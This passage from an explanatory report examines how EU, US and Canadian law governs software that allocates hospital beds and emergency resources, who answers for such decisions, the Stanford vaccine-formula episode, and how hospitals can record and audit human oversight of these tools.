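Very little of this binds a hospital yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The main reasons, according to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that the technical standards and the national bodies that would enforce the rules were late.

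The standards matter because a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Providers may therefore have little official detail on what makes a good override until shortly before they have to build one. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, so providers can't count on another delay.

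A system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For example, two ambulance services, one run by a public authority and one wholly private, might start using the same dispatch tool in March 2027. If the vendor never redesigns it, the public service's tool must still meet the requirements by August 2030, but the private service's tool might never have to, even though its callers face the same risks.

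Some triage software is also a medical device, and it can become high-risk through the Act's rules on regulated products, which start in August 2028. The Omnibus narrowed part of this route by limiting the "safety components" of a product to those meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves only efficiency or convenience doesn't count, so a tool for filling beds more efficiently is unlikely to become high-risk this way.

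The European Commission's guidelines are even less settled. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and describes its examples as open to updating. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the final version was due by the end of the year. The draft is not binding, although national regulators will probably follow its approach. A provider who designs a transfer list around one of its examples takes the risk that the example will change.

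### When a score is already the decision

The GDPR applies now. How its Article 22 applies to a tool depends almost entirely on what the human reviewer does, whereas having a reviewer doesn't change the tool's category under the AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Solely automated decisions of this kind can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

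European data protection authorities have said in guidance that decisions affecting someone's access to health services can be significant enough to qualify. They also say that token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. An organisation would therefore have a weak defence if its clerk just clicked "accept", although an outsider would find it hard to prove how carefully the clerk had looked.

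In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

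The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank that made the formal decision couldn't explain the score, and the company that could explain it claimed it had made no decision.

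The same gap could arise in a hospital. Suppose a regional centre sends each hospital a risk score for every patient who might be transferred, and the doctors nearly always follow it. The centre would say that the doctors decide, but the doctors couldn't explain how the score was calculated. Under the court's reasoning, the score itself might count as the decision, and the centre would then need a legal basis for it under Article 22. However, the judgment concerned loans, and a court might treat clinical decisions differently.

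The court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case said that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial followed the software's advice 80.9 per cent of the time, and it is unclear whether that would count as relying on it "strongly". An override log would be relevant evidence, and the blind cases described earlier would help a hospital show that its staff had made their own judgements.

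Article 22 can also cover older software, such as a fixed formula written 20 years ago, because it refers to automated processing, not to AI. It doesn't cover a forecast of the total number of beds, because that isn't a decision about an individual.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The main US rule for government use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. It covers federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It does not cover state ambulance services or private hospitals.

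The memorandum's strictest duties apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health and safety, or access to critical government services. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and some medical uses. "Principal basis" is close to the European court's "draws strongly", and it raises the same problem of measuring how much people rely on a tool.

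For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable, and give affected people access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to implement and document these practices. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Grounds for a waiver include an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, which an emergency agency could plausibly claim during a hurricane.

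There is little public information about how far the health and emergency agencies had complied by the deadline. Outsiders depend mostly on each agency's published list of AI uses, which can reveal very little. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) describes one entry. Since January 2025, the Energy Department has used a Dataminr tool that processes text to report incidents near the department's sites, including those of its nuclear weapons agency. The department's inventory describes the AI as working "in place of a large team" and doesn't explain how the department manages the risks. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions before publication.

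The full entry refers to a team that would have done "coding and development", so the tool may mostly have replaced programmers, not the emergency staff the phrase suggests. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, told FedScoop that the tool appeared to substitute for federal employees who would build and staff a similar system in-house. He also said that it was designed to augment human expertise, not necessarily to replace it.

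The missing information doesn't prove a breach, because the inventory seems to have come out before the April deadline and a tool that only reports incidents may not be high-impact. But the entry leaves out who receives the alerts, whether anyone checks them and what happens when the tool misses a fire. For an emergency tool, those facts would be more useful than the number of programmers it saved, which the entry does include.

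### When only a clinician may refuse

American health insurance rules come closest to banning refusals by software. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people. Before such a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Federal officials explained in 2024 that plans may use algorithms to help, but must base the decision on the individual patient. For example, a plan can't end a patient's stay in a nursing facility merely because software predicted that similar patients go home after 17 days.

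Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may judge medical necessity, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Texas and Arizona passed laws with a similar aim in 2025.

The California law resembles Nowak's rule and improves on it by including "delay". Green's doubts about human reviewers still apply, because the law can't ensure that the physician reads the file carefully.

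These rules govern who may refuse to pay for care, but not how a hospital allocates its last bed. Hospital C may be full even if the patient's insurer has approved everything, and in that case nobody has made a decision that the California law would cover.

### Canada's line between levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making addresses human control more directly than M-25-21. It applies when federal departments use software, whether rules-based or machine learning, to make administrative decisions or to assist the people who make them. Before launch, the department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, depending on how serious and how reversible the effects could be.

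At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects may be hard or impossible to reverse, the process must include specific points at which people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. This makes approval mode a legal requirement, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act does not go that far.

Tying the requirement to reversibility makes sense for allocation. A department could let software assign places in a routine training course but not decide who loses disability support. The directive doesn't apply to most Canadian hospitals, though, because they are a provincial responsibility. It wouldn't have covered the forecasting spreadsheet in London, Ontario, even if the spreadsheet had chosen the patients.

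### Ordinary supply and staffing forecasts

Most of the planning tools that hospitals use today fall outside these special duties. A forecast of glove use, ward staffing needs or Saturday's arrivals makes no decision about an identifiable person. General law still applies, including the duty to provide safe care. In the EU, providers and deployers of any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus softened this rule, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

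A small change to the software can make a staffing tool high-risk under the EU AI Act. Predicting that a ward needs six nurses on Friday is an ordinary forecast. If the tool also decides which six should work, based on their past absences or how fast they complete tasks, it falls under a separate entry in Annex III on managing workers. Point 4(b) of that entry covers systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits.

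The exclusion reasonably spares ordinary forecasts the full set of duties, since a small hospital shouldn't need a rights assessment to order gloves. But it also covers forecasts that largely determine how resources are allocated. A hospital that staffs 41 beds because its records omit the patients it turned away has made an allocation decision that affects everyone who arrives on a busy night. The AI Act, M-25-21 and the California law would not require anyone to review that number.

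## Who answers for a decision, and what record is needed?

A hospital can name the person who must review how many beds it staffs, even where no law requires it to. That person answers for only part of what happens on a busy night, because other people chose the AI tool's objective, bought and tested the tool, and decided how many staff would be on duty to check it.

| Responsibility | In a hospital | In an emergency operations centre | What this person must explain |
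|---|---|---|---|
| The rule or objective | Medical director | Head of the agency | Why the rule weighs one harm more heavily than another |
| The tool's performance | Head of clinical informatics, with the vendor | Planning section chief, with the vendor | How wrong the forecasts have been, and when staff should stop using them |
| The single decision | Bed manager or triage officer | Operations or logistics section chief | What they knew, and why they chose as they did |
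| The resources for checking | Chief operating officer | Chief executive of the city or county | How many people, how much time and what training the checkers had |

An emergency operations centre is where an agency coordinates its response, and clinical informatics is the team that looks after software for clinicians. Other job titles would do, provided each person has power over what they answer for.

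Suppose a bed manager sends a patient to Hospital C, which has no nurse for the bed. If she knew this, she has to explain her decision. If the tool lacked roster data, which the head of clinical informatics could have added, she has much less to explain. If the rule was to fill every open bed, the medical director answers for it. If the bed manager had only 15 seconds to review the tool's proposal and no colleague to phone the ward, the chief operating officer answers for that. Several of them may be at fault.

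Small agencies can't divide the work like this. Greenberg and Anderson report that nearly a quarter of local emergency-management agencies in the United States have no dedicated staff, so one part-time official may choose the rule, watch the tool and make the decisions. That official shouldn't also be held responsible for the understaffing. Greenberg and Anderson recommend that the chief executive or a delegate oversee accountability for AI, together with the leaders of operations, IT and purchasing.

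### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology.

One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the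 accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but it had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Under its certification, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so officially only the pilot can fail.

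Elish accepts that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes. She chose a few famous cases and studied mainly public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her work shows how operators can come to be blamed but not how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took most of the blame, not the technicians. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents.

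A bed manager is in a worse position than those technicians because her name is on the decision, she could have clicked "reject", and a death in a corridor may be in the news by morning. The comparison suggests a hospital should not announce a cause in the first few days.

As a remedy, Elish suggests certifying the person and the machine together, though she leaves the details to later research. A hospital could do this in the kind of pre-launch trial Green wants, by giving its own bed managers recommendations at the rate they will face at night. If the managers miss most of the errors, a contract clause that leaves "final responsibility" with the user shouldn't protect the vendor or the hospital's leaders.

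More specific labels for errors would also help. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, an air-accident investigator who wanted to replace "pilot error" with categories such as error induced by the aircraft's design, error from ignorance and deliberate bad practice. If a hospital records "accepted a bed with no nurse because the screen showed no roster" instead of "human error", it can see that the screen needs fixing, rather than assuming that the person needs retraining.

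### Stanford's vaccine list

Leaders can also protect themselves by blaming the software. In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system and medical school in California, was about to receive its first COVID-19 vaccines. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) lists first shipments of 3,900 and 975 doses. NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reports that the first group to be vaccinated included only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training). The group also included some senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

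Stanford had ranked its staff with a formula that gave each person a score from 0 to 3.48. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, people got points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger. They also got points for their job and department, based on how common COVID-19 was there, the share of tests that were positive and the share of all tests collected. The remaining points were based on state health guidelines.

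*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) points out that the algorithm was a rules-based formula, not machine learning. The AI Incident Database classifies the case under machine learning, although it describes the formula as rules-based. A learned model could fail in the same way, because the failure came from the objective, a gap in the data and the lack of a simple test.

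Most medical residents are too old for the points given at 25 and far too young for those given at 65. They also move between units, so they apparently had no location on file and got no credit for working on COVID-19 wards. A formula that adds up points can count a missing entry as zero, so a doctor who works in intensive care every day may score the same as one who never sees patients.

The formula's objective was also a choice. Ross and Brodwin infer that the formula gave preventing deaths more weight than preventing infections, which favours age over exposure. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said that any weighting puts some group further back. He's right, but someone still has to answer for the choice. Committees can also get this wrong without software. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, argue that federal advisers on vaccine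 allocation recommended a protocol that contradicted their own principles, for instance by using age 75 or over as the only sign of a high risk of death in one phase.

The most useful explanation came from Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department. She wrote that the formula placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders did not notice that almost none would be in the first 5,000, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). If so, more than 640 residents were in the second 5,000. The ranking looked acceptable for 10,000 doses but was indefensible for 5,000, so whoever approves a ranking has to check it against the actual supply.

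The check would have been easy. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, and would soon have seen how few residents qualified.

Published accounts do not seem to name who approved the formula. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) mentions a vaccine committee, several of whose members declined interviews. The chief residents wrote that leaders had found the error on Tuesday 15 December and decided not to revise the plan before releasing it. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known. He said the lists were drafts for review that people took as final once released, and that corrections began on Thursday. A dated record of the approval would have settled the matter.

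On Friday residents protested at the hospital. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) quotes Tim Morrison, a director there, telling them that "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked. One resident wrote in an email to NPR that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times, and that those who approved the decisions were responsible.

Stanford's leaders took "complete responsibility" in a letter that day. That was better than blaming the formula, but a collective apology doesn't require any particular person to explain why age counted for so much.

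The correction was quick but chaotic at first. On Friday evening, staff queued for whatever doses were left. Department heads then listed their people at highest risk, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine. A new method put staff in emergency, intensive-care and COVID-19 units first, those in other hospital areas next, and outpatient and remote workers last, while still considering age and health. Faculty members on the original list waited until the front-line trainees had received their doses. Stanford also created a governance committee and a progress dashboard, and the chief residents gained a say in hospital committees.

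The nearby UCSF Medical Center used a simpler rule that started from exposure, rather than such a formula. Its committee, which included ethics experts, put everyone who worked in the riskiest areas, including cleaners, into one priority group, and at least some staff got their appointments by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents.

### What to write down

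A record should let a stranger reconstruct the decision a year later. The entry below is for an invented night in the winter surge, with the system in approval mode.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast and version | Bed forecast 4.2, run at 18:30 on data from 18:10. Hospital A has 19 patients in 20 beds and about a 30% chance of overflow tomorrow |
| Recommendation | Move patient 212 to Hospital C, bed 4, tonight |
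| Decision | Rejected. Patient stays at Hospital A; transfer booked for 08:00 |
| Person | M. Byrne, night bed manager, own login |
| Time available | Proposal arrived 18:32, opened 18:41, decided 18:44. Ambulance crew free until 19:15. Eleven other proposals waiting |
| Reason | Ward short of staff. Sister at Hospital C says bed 4 has no nurse until 07:00 |
| Outcome (added next day) | Roster confirms no nurse until 07:00. Hospital A peaked at 20 patients. Patient arrived 08:50, stable |

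Software can fill in the forecast, the recommendation and the times. Byrne only has to choose a reason and type a sentence. If that takes her 20 seconds, recording ten high-stakes decisions an hour takes her a little over three minutes.

The version number and the age of the data let an analyst rerun the forecast. Without them, the vendor can say it has since fixed the tool, and nobody can tell whether the tool was at fault that night. A record of how long Byrne had to decide protects her. It is also evidence about the chief operating officer, who left her with 11 other proposals waiting.

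Hospital A did not overflow, but there was a 30 per cent chance that it would, and Byrne's decision would have been just as sound if it had overflowed. A reviewer should therefore first ask whether her stated reason was true and whether she could have known better.

In veto mode, the software should record silence as "no response", never as "approved". Staff should correct an entry by adding a dated line under their own name, not by overwriting it.

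Stanford needed a different record because its mistake was in the rule, not in any one person's place on the list. Whoever approves a rule should sign a page that states the objective in a sentence, lists the weights, gives an expiry date and shows who comes out at the top and bottom given the actual supply. A line on that page showing that 7 of 1,300 residents were in the first 5,000 would probably have stopped the release.

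### Testing the oversight

An organisation can test its oversight in several ways, but the support for these methods is mostly reasoning and single examples. The randomised trials in Copenhagen and Sweden tested software, not the audits and protections around it.

The simplest test is to review a sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a month, staff overrode 80 and accepted 920, of which 20 were wrong. One reviewer could read all 80 overrides. If she also reads 50 accepted cases chosen at random, she has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors, and might wrongly conclude that staff catch everything. If she reads 200, she should find about four errors, and the chance of finding none drops below 1 per cent.

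The reviewer should first judge each case from what was on the screen at the time, without knowing what the bed manager chose or how the patient fared. A second reviewer should judge some of the same cases, because if the two often disagree, the hospital has no firm standard for calling a bed manager wrong. Audits can uncover problems, as when federal staff checked raw organ data and found altered answers, but it is less clear whether they lead to better allocation.

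Exercises with planted errors measure the share of errors caught more directly. The hospital adds a few false recommendations to the list, such as a bed on a ward with no nurse, and counts how many of them staff reject. Airport security services do something similar by using software to add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a bed manager accepts a planted error, the software must block it and tell her at once. The hospital should not plant errors during a real surge.

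Small exercises give only a rough estimate of how many errors staff catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. Practice on obvious planted errors may not help staff catch subtle real ones, so the hospital should base the planted errors on mistakes the tool has made. Time also limits what exercises can cover. One official told Greenberg and Anderson that her jurisdiction never got round to running an exercise on the knock-on effects of COVID-19.

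None of this will work if staff expect punishment. The resident who wrote to NPR asked for anonymity because she feared for her next job, and many of the Oslo dispatchers kept to their protocol because they feared complaints. A hospital could promise in writing not to discipline anyone who overrides the system within their authority, for an honest reason recorded at the time, even if the patient does badly. The promise should not cover favours to friends or reasons the person knew were false.

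The promise of protection should also cover people who accept a recommendation in good faith. Otherwise the hospital only shifts the fear from rejecting recommendations to accepting them. The Oslo interviews are good evidence of the problem, but they don't show that such a promise would solve it, and staff will probably believe the promise only after they have seen a colleague protected.

The people affected can also find mistakes, if they know a decision was made. A notice should state what part the software played, the main reason for the decision, which person or office is responsible for it, and how and by when to object. Greenberg and Anderson write that one jurisdiction has published a report on how it uses AI. This is a start, but people can't learn from it what happened in their own cases.

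Appeals correct some decisions, as they did in Australia's home-care scheme, but only for people who apply. Stanford's residents got their list changed within days, but they numbered more than a thousand, worked in the building and had reporters' attention, advantages that a patient on a trolley lacks. When a patient needs a bed tonight, the appeal most likely to help is a phone call from the patient's own doctor, before the ambulance leaves, to someone with the power to change the decision.
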